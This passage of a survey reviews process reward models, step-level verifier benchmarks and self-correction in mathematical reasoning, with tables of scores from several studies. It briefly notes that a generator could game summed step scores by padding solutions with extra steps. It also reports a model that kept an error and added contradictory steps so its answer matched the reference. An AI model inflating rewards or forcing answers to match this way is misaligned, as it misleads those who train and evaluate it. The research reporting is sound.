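Adding each step's score to the scores of all later steps turns 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 into 1.8, 0.9 and 0.1. The method then subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, as GRPO does with rewards. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the result stays the same if a trick learned by the generator raises all these sums by the same amount or multiplies them all by the same factor. The proof does not cover padding a single solution with extra steps, which increases the sums for all the steps before them.

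A second, unrelated *PRIME*, by Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), is a benchmark for verifiers. To test whether good verifiers are also useful for training, they trained generators with a stricter reward. A solution earns 1 if its answer is right and a judge, the open model GPT-OSS-120B, finds the derivation sound, and 0 otherwise. The judge assesses the whole derivation at once, so there are no step scores to add up or to inflate with extra steps.

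### What the comparisons control for

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) used neither a PRM nor a judge. It trained a model with half a billion weights on GSM8K, and the process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched calculations in the reference solutions. The table lists this result with the others. "7B" means 7 billion weights, and scores are comparable only within a study because the test sets differ.

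| Study | Generator | How step or derivation judgments enter training | Answers only | With the judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | 7B | average step score added to the reward | 49.9% | 47.3% |
| Ye and colleagues | 7B | PROF | 49.9% | 51.7% |
| Agrawal and colleagues | 1.5B | product of step scores as the only reward | 24.8% | 10.0% |
| Agrawal and colleagues | 1.5B | VeriGate | 24.8% | 27.8% |
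| Rezaei Ravari and colleagues | 1.5B | process score added without centring | 69.7% | 67.8% |
| Rezaei Ravari and colleagues | 1.5B | PROGRS | 69.7% | 74.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | 8B | right answers rewarded only if the derivation is sound | 37.1% | 41.7% |
| Palandye and colleagues | 0.5B | share of steps matching the reference solution | 53.8% | 63.7% |

In all three studies that used a PRM, the generator got worse with raw step scores and improved with scores tied to the answer. This agreement is more convincing than any individual gain, because some of the gains have other possible explanations.

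Ye and colleagues have the best controls. Selecting solutions at random, with the same balance of right and wrong, was only slightly better than ordinary GRPO, so most of PROF's benefit came from using the PRM to select solutions. PROF still did better when they counted the computation for sampling, training and scoring. However, the PRM was not very selective. Discarding the lower-ranked half of the right-answer solutions removed 66% of the flawed ones, compared with 50% expected by chance. About 18% of the remaining solutions were flawed.

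Agrawal and colleagues report that VeriGate brings improvements of about 20% for the small model and 12% for the 7B model, but these are averages of relative gains. For the 7B model, a rise from 6.7% to 10.0% on the AIME, which is one more problem out of 30, counts as a gain of 50%. In percentage points, the average gains are 3.0 for the small model and 1.6 for the 7B model. Most of the small model's gain came from using the PRM only on groups in which every answer was wrong. Without that restriction, its average fell to 21.7%, below ordinary GRPO. The restricted version reached 26.7% even when it used the product of the step scores.

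The outcome-only model compared with PROGRS in the table learned from 16 attempts at each problem, while PROGRS learned from 8, which seems to favour the outcome-only model. But PROGRS also needed a PRM with 7 billion weights to score every attempt by a generator with 1.5 billion, and Rezaei Ravari and colleagues did not fully account for this extra computation. With a 7B generator, PROGRS scored higher than the better outcome-only model on MATH-500 (81.5% compared with 77.3%) but lower on AMC 2023 (57.0% compared with 66.0%).

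Wang and colleagues used the same judge in both conditions, once to check only the answer and once to check the derivation too, so the 4.6-point gain does not come from a better judge. The gain is somewhat surprising, because GPT-OSS-120B recognised only 46% of the benchmark's lucky guesses, meaning right answers with flawed derivations. But the benchmark contains only solutions on which this model had given inconsistent verdicts, so the model probably catches more lucky guesses in ordinary training. With a 14-billion-parameter generator, the average rose from 43.2% to 47.1%, but this average is harder to trust because the score on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, fell from 41.3% to 31.6%.

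The largest gain in the table is the weakest evidence about PRMs, because the process reward in Palandye and colleagues' experiment came from the reference solutions, which contain information that the answer alone does not. The reward may have helped simply by giving the model more information about each problem. Mixing the two rewards gave 61.1% with nine-tenths of the weight on steps and 49.3% with one-tenth. The latter was worse than rewarding answers alone, but because each condition was run only once, it is unclear whether the drop is real.

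Better answers also did not always come with better reasoning. Palandye and colleagues checked 45 solutions from each model for contradictions and unsupported jumps. They found that 22% of the step-trained model's solutions were valid, compared with 40% of the answer-trained model's, although the abstract describes the step-trained model's reasoning as more valid. The step-trained model's solutions differed in length from the reference solutions by 6.5 steps on average, despite a penalty for excessive length. Matching individual calculations evidently did not ensure a coherent argument.

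Among solutions with right answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found flaws in 6% after training with PROF, compared with 8% after ordinary GRPO and 26% for the untrained model. Rewarding answers alone therefore seems to have removed most of the flawed reasoning that Claude could detect. Part of the drop from 26% to 8% may reflect which problems each model solved, and Claude may have missed subtler errors.

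## Meta-reasoning as a test of models

Researchers also test models by having them judge solutions. In a meta-reasoning test, a model gets a problem and a written solution. The model must classify the solution as correct or incorrect and, if it is incorrect, identify the first-error step and explain the error. For solution B to the pencil problem, a complete response would be that the solution is incorrect and the first error is in step 2, because 24 − 9 is 15, not 14.

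Judging a solution differs from solving the problem because a judge has to follow someone else's reasoning, while a solver can use any method that reaches the answer. Judging also differs from correcting, because a model can correct a wrong solution by starting again, without finding the error. Because models may overlook their own typical errors, most meta-reasoning tests use solutions from other models.

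### MR-GSM8K and its score

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MR-GSM8K*, turned GSM8K into a meta-reasoning test. They had MetaMath-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, write solutions at temperature 1, and aimed for right answers about half the time. Annotators then judged the steps. The test has 2,999 solutions, of which 1,428 are correct and 1,571 incorrect. They come from three types of question:

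- original GSM8K problems (1,418 solutions)
- the same kind of problem with a request for a program as the solution (222)
- reversed problems, which give the answer and hide one of the numbers (1,359). For example, Tom gets X car washes a month at $15 each and pays $720 a year, so X is 4.

To score the verdicts, Zeng and colleagues use the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. Let TP be the number of correct solutions the model accepts, FN the correct ones it rejects, TN the incorrect ones it rejects and FP the incorrect ones it accepts. Then

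MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for a perfect judge and about 0 for one that guesses. GPT-4-Turbo accepted 69.5% of the correct solutions (about 992) and rejected 91.8% of the incorrect ones (about 1,442), which gives an MCC of 0.633. A model that rejected every solution would have an accuracy of 52%, but Zeng and colleagues would give it no credit for its verdicts.

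Two more measures cover only the incorrect solutions. Step accuracy is the share in which the model names the right first-error step, and explanation accuracy is the share in which it also explains the error correctly. The overall score is

MR-Score = w₁ × max(0, MCC) + w₂ × step accuracy + w₃ × explanation accuracy.

The paper does not state the weights, but 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 reproduce its published scores. For GPT-4-Turbo, 0.2 × 63.3 + 0.3 × 48.8 + 0.5 × 46.3 = 50.5. The table's scores are out of 100 and come from prompts without examples.

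| Model | Correct solutions accepted | Incorrect solutions rejected | MCC | Step accuracy | Explanation accuracy | MR-Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 69.5 | 91.8 | 63.3 | 48.8 | 46.3 | 50.5 |
| Llama3-70B | 67.6 | 83.0 | 51.3 | 38.9 | 32.7 | 38.3 |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 60.1 | 87.2 | 49.4 | 26.8 | 23.8 | 29.8 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 35.1 | 89.8 | 30.0 | 25.2 | 19.9 | 23.5 |
| Phi-3 (3.8 billion weights) | 11.3 | 98.5 | 20.4 | 32.9 | 18.0 | 22.9 |
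| Qwen1.5-72B | 83.7 | 57.1 | 42.0 | 19.1 | 13.5 | 20.9 |
| MetaMath-70B | 7.8 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

DeepSeek-v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet were close to GPT-4 on GSM8K itself, but here they were 21 and 27 points behind GPT-4-Turbo. Even GPT-4-Turbo made elementary mistakes. It approved a solution that gave 11/8 of $72 as $90 instead of $99. In another solution, it rejected the correct equation 112 − 3x = 85 in favor of 3x = 112 − 85, which is the same equation rearranged.

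Zeng and colleagues conclude that models that solve problems well may understand the reasoning only superficially. The wide spread of scores is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Several models already scored near the maximum on GSM8K, which left little room for their scores to differ, so almost any harder test would have spread them out.

The weights also matter, because false alarms affect only the MCC, which counts for a fifth of the score. A model that rejected all 2,999 solutions but correctly explained every real error would score 80. Phi-3 rejected 89% of the correct solutions but scored higher than Qwen1.5-72B, which rejected 16%. Phi-3 was much worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, with an MCC of 20.4 compared with 42.0 for Qwen1.5-72B, although Zeng and colleagues cite it as evidence that a small model can match one about twenty times its size.

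### Failures that are not about mathematics

MetaMath-70B's score of zero is weak evidence about its ability to find errors. It accepted 7.8% of correct solutions and rejected 0.3% of incorrect ones, so most of its replies can't have contained a usable verdict. Zeng and colleagues report that this model and WizardMath, another mathematics specialist, kept answering the question instead of judging the solution. Fine-tuning on GSM8K-style problems had evidently narrowed what they could do, which is a different weakness from being unable to follow an argument.

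Worked examples in the prompt did not fix the problem and introduced a bias. Zeng and colleagues tried three examples, two correct solutions and one incorrect. Claude 3 Haiku then accepted 99.0% of correct solutions instead of 70.4%, but rejected only 8.1% of incorrect ones instead of 51.7%. Varying the number of correct examples also shifted other models' verdicts, though Phi-3 and Llama3-8B shifted in the opposite direction from Llama3-70B.

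Explanations are also hard to mark automatically. In an earlier round of tests, GPT-4-Turbo and human experts both marked the models' explanations and agreed on 82% of them. GPT-4-Turbo was more lenient, accepting 732 of GPT-4's explanations for 823 correctly located errors, while the experts accepted 677. Using GPT-4-Turbo's marks instead of the experts' raised GPT-4's MR-Score only from 49.5 to 51.2, so automatic marking seems good enough for comparing models that are far apart.

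Later tests mostly leave out the explanation. MR-Ben, which Zeng and a larger team released in 2024, applies the same approach to 5,975 solutions, with harder questions from sources such as the MMLU exam set.

### ProcessBench and the harmonic mean

ProcessBench asks for less than MR-GSM8K but uses harder problems. The model only has to give the number of the first-error step, or −1 if there is no error. Zheng and colleagues calculate two accuracies, one on erroneous solutions and one on correct solutions, and combine them as

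F1 = 2 × (accuracy on erroneous) × (accuracy on correct) / (accuracy on erroneous + accuracy on correct).

The F1 score here is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on erroneous solutions and its accuracy on correct ones, so it stays close to the lower of the two. On the Omni-MATH problems, the PRM trained on PRM800K found the first error in 29.8% of the erroneous solutions and accepted 86.3% of the correct ones. Its F1 is 2 × 29.8 × 86.3 / 116.1 = 44.3, while the ordinary average would be 58.1. A model that accepts every solution gets 0. The name is slightly misleading, because F1 usually means the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

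The table gives the two accuracies for the easiest and hardest sets of problems. The last column averages the F1 scores for all four sets.

| Model | GSM8K, erroneous | GSM8K, correct | Omni-MATH, erroneous | Omni-MATH, correct | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | 49.8 | 96.9 | 19.0 | 96.3 | 45.5 |
| PRM trained on PRM800K | 53.1 | 95.3 | 29.8 | 86.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 62.8 | 96.9 | 36.6 | 90.9 | 61.2 |
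| GPT-4o | 70.0 | 91.2 | 45.2 | 65.6 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 81.6 | 95.3 | 55.7 | 68.0 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | 88.9 | 97.9 | 74.8 | 91.7 | 87.9 |

The two reasoning models, QwQ-32B-Preview and o1-mini, did best. In 2024, o1-mini was 26 points ahead of GPT-4o. According to Zheng and colleagues, models that write critiques have an advantage because they can think more before giving a verdict.

QwQ's score is not directly comparable with those of GPT-4o and o1-mini, because the open models took a majority vote over eight attempts while GPT-4o and o1-mini had one. With a single attempt at temperature 0, QwQ averaged only 49.1, well below GPT-4o. In that setting it accepted only 67.4% of the correct GSM8K solutions, so some of its attempts may have failed for reasons other than misreading the mathematics.

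### Inserted errors

ProcessBench shows how often a model finds errors but not which kinds it misses. Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBENCH*, which has 6,216 solutions and 83,456 labelled steps in nine categories. They took fully correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o rewrite them to contain a particular fault, such as a contradiction between two steps, a missing condition, circular reasoning or a redundant step. One category has 165 solutions without errors, to test whether a model accepts different correct approaches to the same problem.

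Their PRMScore combines two F1 scores, one for recognising correct steps and one for faulty steps. People scored 83.8. The best models, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o1-mini, scored 68.8, although o1-mini judged only 394 of the solutions. Models had particular trouble with redundant and circular steps. The best model averaged 66.2 on those two categories, compared with 81.0 for people.

Many of the models accepted almost every step. ReasonEval-7B, a PRM trained on PRM800K, recognised 95.5% of the correct steps but only 21.2% of the faulty ones. This bias raises scores on the 165 error-free solutions, where several models scored 100, so a high score there is not a sign of careful checking.

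Inserting errors lets researchers control the type of error, but the results may not carry over to mistakes that models make naturally. GPT-4o also did not always insert a proper error. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the solutions and judged just over 92% of the changes correct and reasonable. Unlike most other datasets, PRMBench counts redundant steps as faulty.

### Olympiad proofs

Hard2Verify uses errors that strong models made naturally. Pandit and colleagues collected 80 problems from recent olympiads, and 78.5% of the test's 200 solutions answer open-ended questions, so a model can rarely judge a solution by comparing final answers. They scored models on three tasks: labelling all 1,860 steps, deciding whether each whole solution is correct, and finding the first error. The main measure is balanced accuracy, the arithmetic mean of a model's accuracy on correct items and its accuracy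 on incorrect items, so a model that accepts everything scores 50%.

| Model | Steps | Whole solutions | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.5 | 89.7 | 70.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4 | 85.7 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78.1 | 83.9 | 64.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6 | 78.2 | 53.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68.9 | 74.0 | 54.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 55.8 | 66.8 | 41.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.3 | 57.0 | 49.4 |

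Balanced accuracy can hide a model's failure to locate errors. Llama-3.3-70B had a balanced accuracy of 49.4 at finding the first error, but the harmonic mean of its accuracies on correct and incorrect solutions was only 2.5. This implies that it accepted about 98% of the correct solutions and located the error in about 1% of the incorrect ones. Its harmonic mean on ProcessBench was 58.0. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B's harmonic mean fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3 on this test.

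Pandit and colleagues found that, across the models they tested, weaker verifiers accepted slightly more of the correct steps but caught far fewer of the errors. The weakest approved nearly every step. Seed-OSS-36B, one of the stronger open models, accepted a general claim that the solution had proved for only one input.

The wording of the task also affected the scores. Pandit and colleagues either asked models directly for the first error or asked them to label every step and took the first "incorrect" label as the answer. Labeling every step raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's harmonic mean from 52.5 to 62.8 but lowered Seed-OSS-36B's from 45.2 to 33.6. A ten-point gap between two models may therefore come from the prompt.

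Increasing reasoning effort helped more reliably than taking a majority vote over repeated attempts. Raising gpt-oss-120B's effort from low to high improved its harmonic mean on steps from 61.5 to 74.6. The same change improved the smaller gpt-oss-20B's score from 59.7 to 70.9, while majority votes over as many as 16 low-effort attempts gave almost no gain. Pandit and colleagues suggest that one careful reading helps more than many hurried ones because a judge has to work through the steps in order.

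In IMO-GradingBench, which Luong and colleagues released in 2025, models grade proofs instead of locating errors. The benchmark has 1,000 proofs for 30 olympiad problems, about 33 for each. Human graders scored the proofs on a four-level scale and gave full marks to roughly 30%. Because each problem has many proofs, the benchmark is useful for testing whether a verifier can pick out a good one.

### Scores in October 2026

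Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues ran four commercial models on ProcessBench, Hard2Verify, PRMBench and IMO-GradingBench while evaluating their own verifiers. The table also includes Qwen3-8B, an open 8-billion-weight model that they did not train as a verifier.

| Model | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify | PRMBench, first error | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.7 | 86.0 | 48.6 | 85.4 |
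| Claude Opus 5 | 84.5 | 81.0 | 47.6 | 81.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.9 | 83.1 | 48.6 | 80.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.8 | 85.5 | 47.1 | 83.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.5 | 52.4 | 47.6 | 58.4 |

Most of these numbers are not comparable with those in the original papers. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had every model label all the steps of a solution, not just find the first error as in the ProcessBench prompt. For PRMBench, they report how often a model finds the first error, not the PRMScore, so Claude Fable 5.1's 48.6 does not mean that it is worse than the 2024 models that scored 68.8. For IMO-GradingBench, they reduced the four grades to "fully correct" or not and used balanced accuracy.

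Both papers report balanced accuracy on whole solutions for Hard2Verify, but they use different prompts. GPT-5 scored 89.7 in the original paper, higher than all four newer models, and o1-mini's 87.9 on ProcessBench is also higher than all four. The newer models are unlikely to be worse judges than o1-mini, so differences in prompting probably account for part of the gap. GPT-5.6 Sol also had extra instructions because it ran through a programming tool, with all the tool's other functions switched off.

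Comparisons within the table are safer. Qwen3-8B and GPT-5.6 Sol score almost the same on ProcessBench, but the proof tests still separate them, by 33 points on Hard2Verify and 25 on IMO-GradingBench. ProcessBench therefore seems to have little use left for comparing strong models.

The nearly identical PRMBench scores probably reflect the benchmark's labels more than the models' abilities. About 24% of PRMBench solutions are in the categories for redundant and circular steps. A model told to mark incorrect steps could reasonably accept a redundant one and so lose the point for that solution.

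Wrong labels also limit the other tests. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that ProcessBench may contain some, especially for olympiad problems. Strong models have found errors that the graders of IMO-GradingBench missed.

### Does judging reveal more than solving?

Zeng and colleagues argue that judging a solution tests understanding better than producing one, because to diagnose an error a model has to work out the right result, examine the assumptions behind each step and consider how the reasoning should have gone. They also argue that the task resists contamination, in which test questions and answers appear in a model's training data.

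A model that has memorised a problem's answer can use it to judge whether a solution is correct, but not to locate the first error, so memorisation is less of a threat to the error-location task. This protection weakens once the labelled solutions are public, because developers can train on them, deliberately or not. Zeng and colleagues accept that models could eventually be optimised for their test too.

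Xia and colleagues built MR-MATH, a set of 83 flawed and 76 sound solutions to problems from the MATH dataset. All of the solutions end in the right answer, so a model cannot identify the flawed ones by checking the final answer. GPT-4 scored 73.2 at telling the two apart and 61.0 at locating the error, using an F1 score averaged over both classes. On the original questions in MR-GSM8K, it had scored 81.7 and 69.0. The MATH problems are harder, so losing the final-answer shortcut can explain only part of the drop.

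Whether judging and solving appear to be separate abilities depends on what researchers compare. Across models, the two are correlated. Pandit and colleagues found that ranking models as verifiers gave roughly the same order as ranking them by their ability to solve very hard problems. Xia and colleagues fine-tuned several base models on the same step labels and found that those better at solving MATH problems generally became better at detecting invalid solutions.

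Training a model to solve problems, however, does not reliably make it better at judging solutions. On ProcessBench, the mathematics-specialised Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct scored 45.5, while the general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 61.2. The specialised model scored lower because it missed more errors. Formatting failures cannot be the main reason, since it accepted more than 94% of the correct solutions in every set. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues likewise found that reinforcement learning on solving problems left a model no better at checking proofs.

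One comparison seems to show that judging steps is easier than generating them. Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each judge its own solutions. Within a solution, the share of steps that the model labelled correctly was usually higher than the share that were right. The researchers take this as a hopeful sign that a verifier need not be as strong as the generator.

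But a model that approved every step would get two equal numbers. If 60% of its steps were right, 60% of its labels would be too. To do better, it would only have to reject more bad steps than good ones. The comparison therefore shows that the models had some ability to find their errors, but not that they could find them reliably.

### Errors missed beside the right solution

If judging a solution is hard only because a model has to solve the problem first, giving it the correct solution should make judging easy. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, tested this with 1,002 student solutions to GSM8K problems and 2,077 solutions from PRM800K. Every solution contained an error, so the models only had to name the first faulty step.

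In one condition, the model received the problem and the student's incorrect solution. In another, it also received the reference solution. In a third, it first used the reference to rewrite the student's solution with as few changes as possible, and then compared the two versions. The table gives the percentage of first errors that each model located.

| Model | GSM8K: no reference | GSM8K: reference | GSM8K: rewritten | PRM800K: no reference | PRM800K: reference | PRM800K: rewritten |
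|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random step | 18.3 | – | – | 9.5 | – | – |
| Llama3.1-405B | 49.9 | 62.4 | 64.8 | 24.1 | 39.5 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4o | 54.5 | 63.6 | 64.6 | 39.3 | 43.7 | 49.4 |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 54.9 | 64.1 | 63.7 | 42.5 | 49.7 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45.0 | 30.4 | 19.1 | 21.9 | 28.5 | 21.5 |

Even with the reference solution, GPT-4o missed more than a third of the first errors in the grade-school problems. Part of the difficulty is matching two solutions that use different methods. In one example, the student's solution takes six steps and introduces an unknown x, while the reference takes three and has no unknown. A rewritten solution that keeps the student's method makes the first difference easier to see, and providing one helped most of the models.

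It made Qwen2.5-72B-Math worse. In one case, the model could solve the problem correctly from scratch, but its "corrected" solution kept the first error and added contradictory steps later so that the final answer would match the reference. The type of error also mattered, and models tended to place the first error much too late when a student had misunderstood the question.

Srivatsa and colleagues also found only a weak link between solving a problem and locating the error in someone else's solution to it. They measured the link with φ, which has the same formula as the MCC, and found values below 0.2. On the grade-school problems, however, a high solve rate can keep φ low even when the link is strong. Llama3.1-405B solves 96.8% of GSM8K. If it solved the same share of these problems and located half the errors, φ could not exceed about 0.18, even if it never located an error in a problem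 it couldn't solve. The weak link on the harder PRM800K problems is better evidence, because the models' solving ability varied more there.

This study's title is too broad for later systems because none of the six models it tested was a reasoning model. On ProcessBench's GSM8K solutions, o1-mini located 88.9% of the first errors in 2024 without a reference solution, compared with 70.0% for GPT-4o. The study does show that to find an error, a judge that knows the right solution still has to work out how the other solution relates to it.

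### Correcting one's own mistakes

Self-correction combines judging and solving: a model reviews its own solution and decides whether to change it. Let p be the accuracy of its first answers, c the chance that it fixes a wrong answer, and b the chance that it spoils a right one. Its accuracy after the review is

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)c.

If 80% of a model's first answers are right, changing 5% of those to wrong answers lowers accuracy by four percentage points. The model then has to fix 20% of its wrong answers to break even. The more accurate the first answers are, the larger the share of wrong answers the model has to fix to offset the same rate of false alarms.

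*BiVerify* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) summarises two earlier findings. Jie Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that models may not reliably improve their own reasoning by revising it without dependable outside feedback. Tyen and colleagues, who created the BIG-Bench Mistake test set, found that models often failed to locate a reasoning error but could correct it once told where it was. Both results suggest that finding errors was a bigger obstacle than fixing them.

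A model may also be too lenient when it checks its own work. In Pandit and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. It also caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in any other model's. But GPT-5 had the most trouble with Gemini's errors too, so Gemini may have missed them because they were harder to spot, not because it was biased.

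Zou and colleagues give the model outside help in the form of software for algebra, exact arithmetic and checking constraints. Their method, BiVerify, has two checks:

1. The backward check ignores the working and tests the answer against the conditions of the problem. For Maya's pencils, it could confirm that 15 + 9 equals 4 × 6.
2. The forward check goes through the main claims of the solution in order and stops at the first one that fails.

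Solution C would pass the backward check, because its answer is 15, but fail the forward check at the step 4 × 6 = 26. The model would then revise the solution. Any revision voids the earlier check results, so the method accepts a solution only if the same version passes both checks.

The researchers tested BiVerify on 170 competition problems with seven configurations of DeepSeek, GPT and Gemini models. Its average accuracy was 13.5 percentage points higher than that of the best existing correction method they tried. It also corrected more wrong answers than either check alone, while making few additional right answers wrong. However, these results measure final answers, and the software did much of the exact calculation. The results are consistent with Huang and colleagues' view that self-correction needs reliable feedback, but they don't show how much a model can improve by rereading its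 work unaided.
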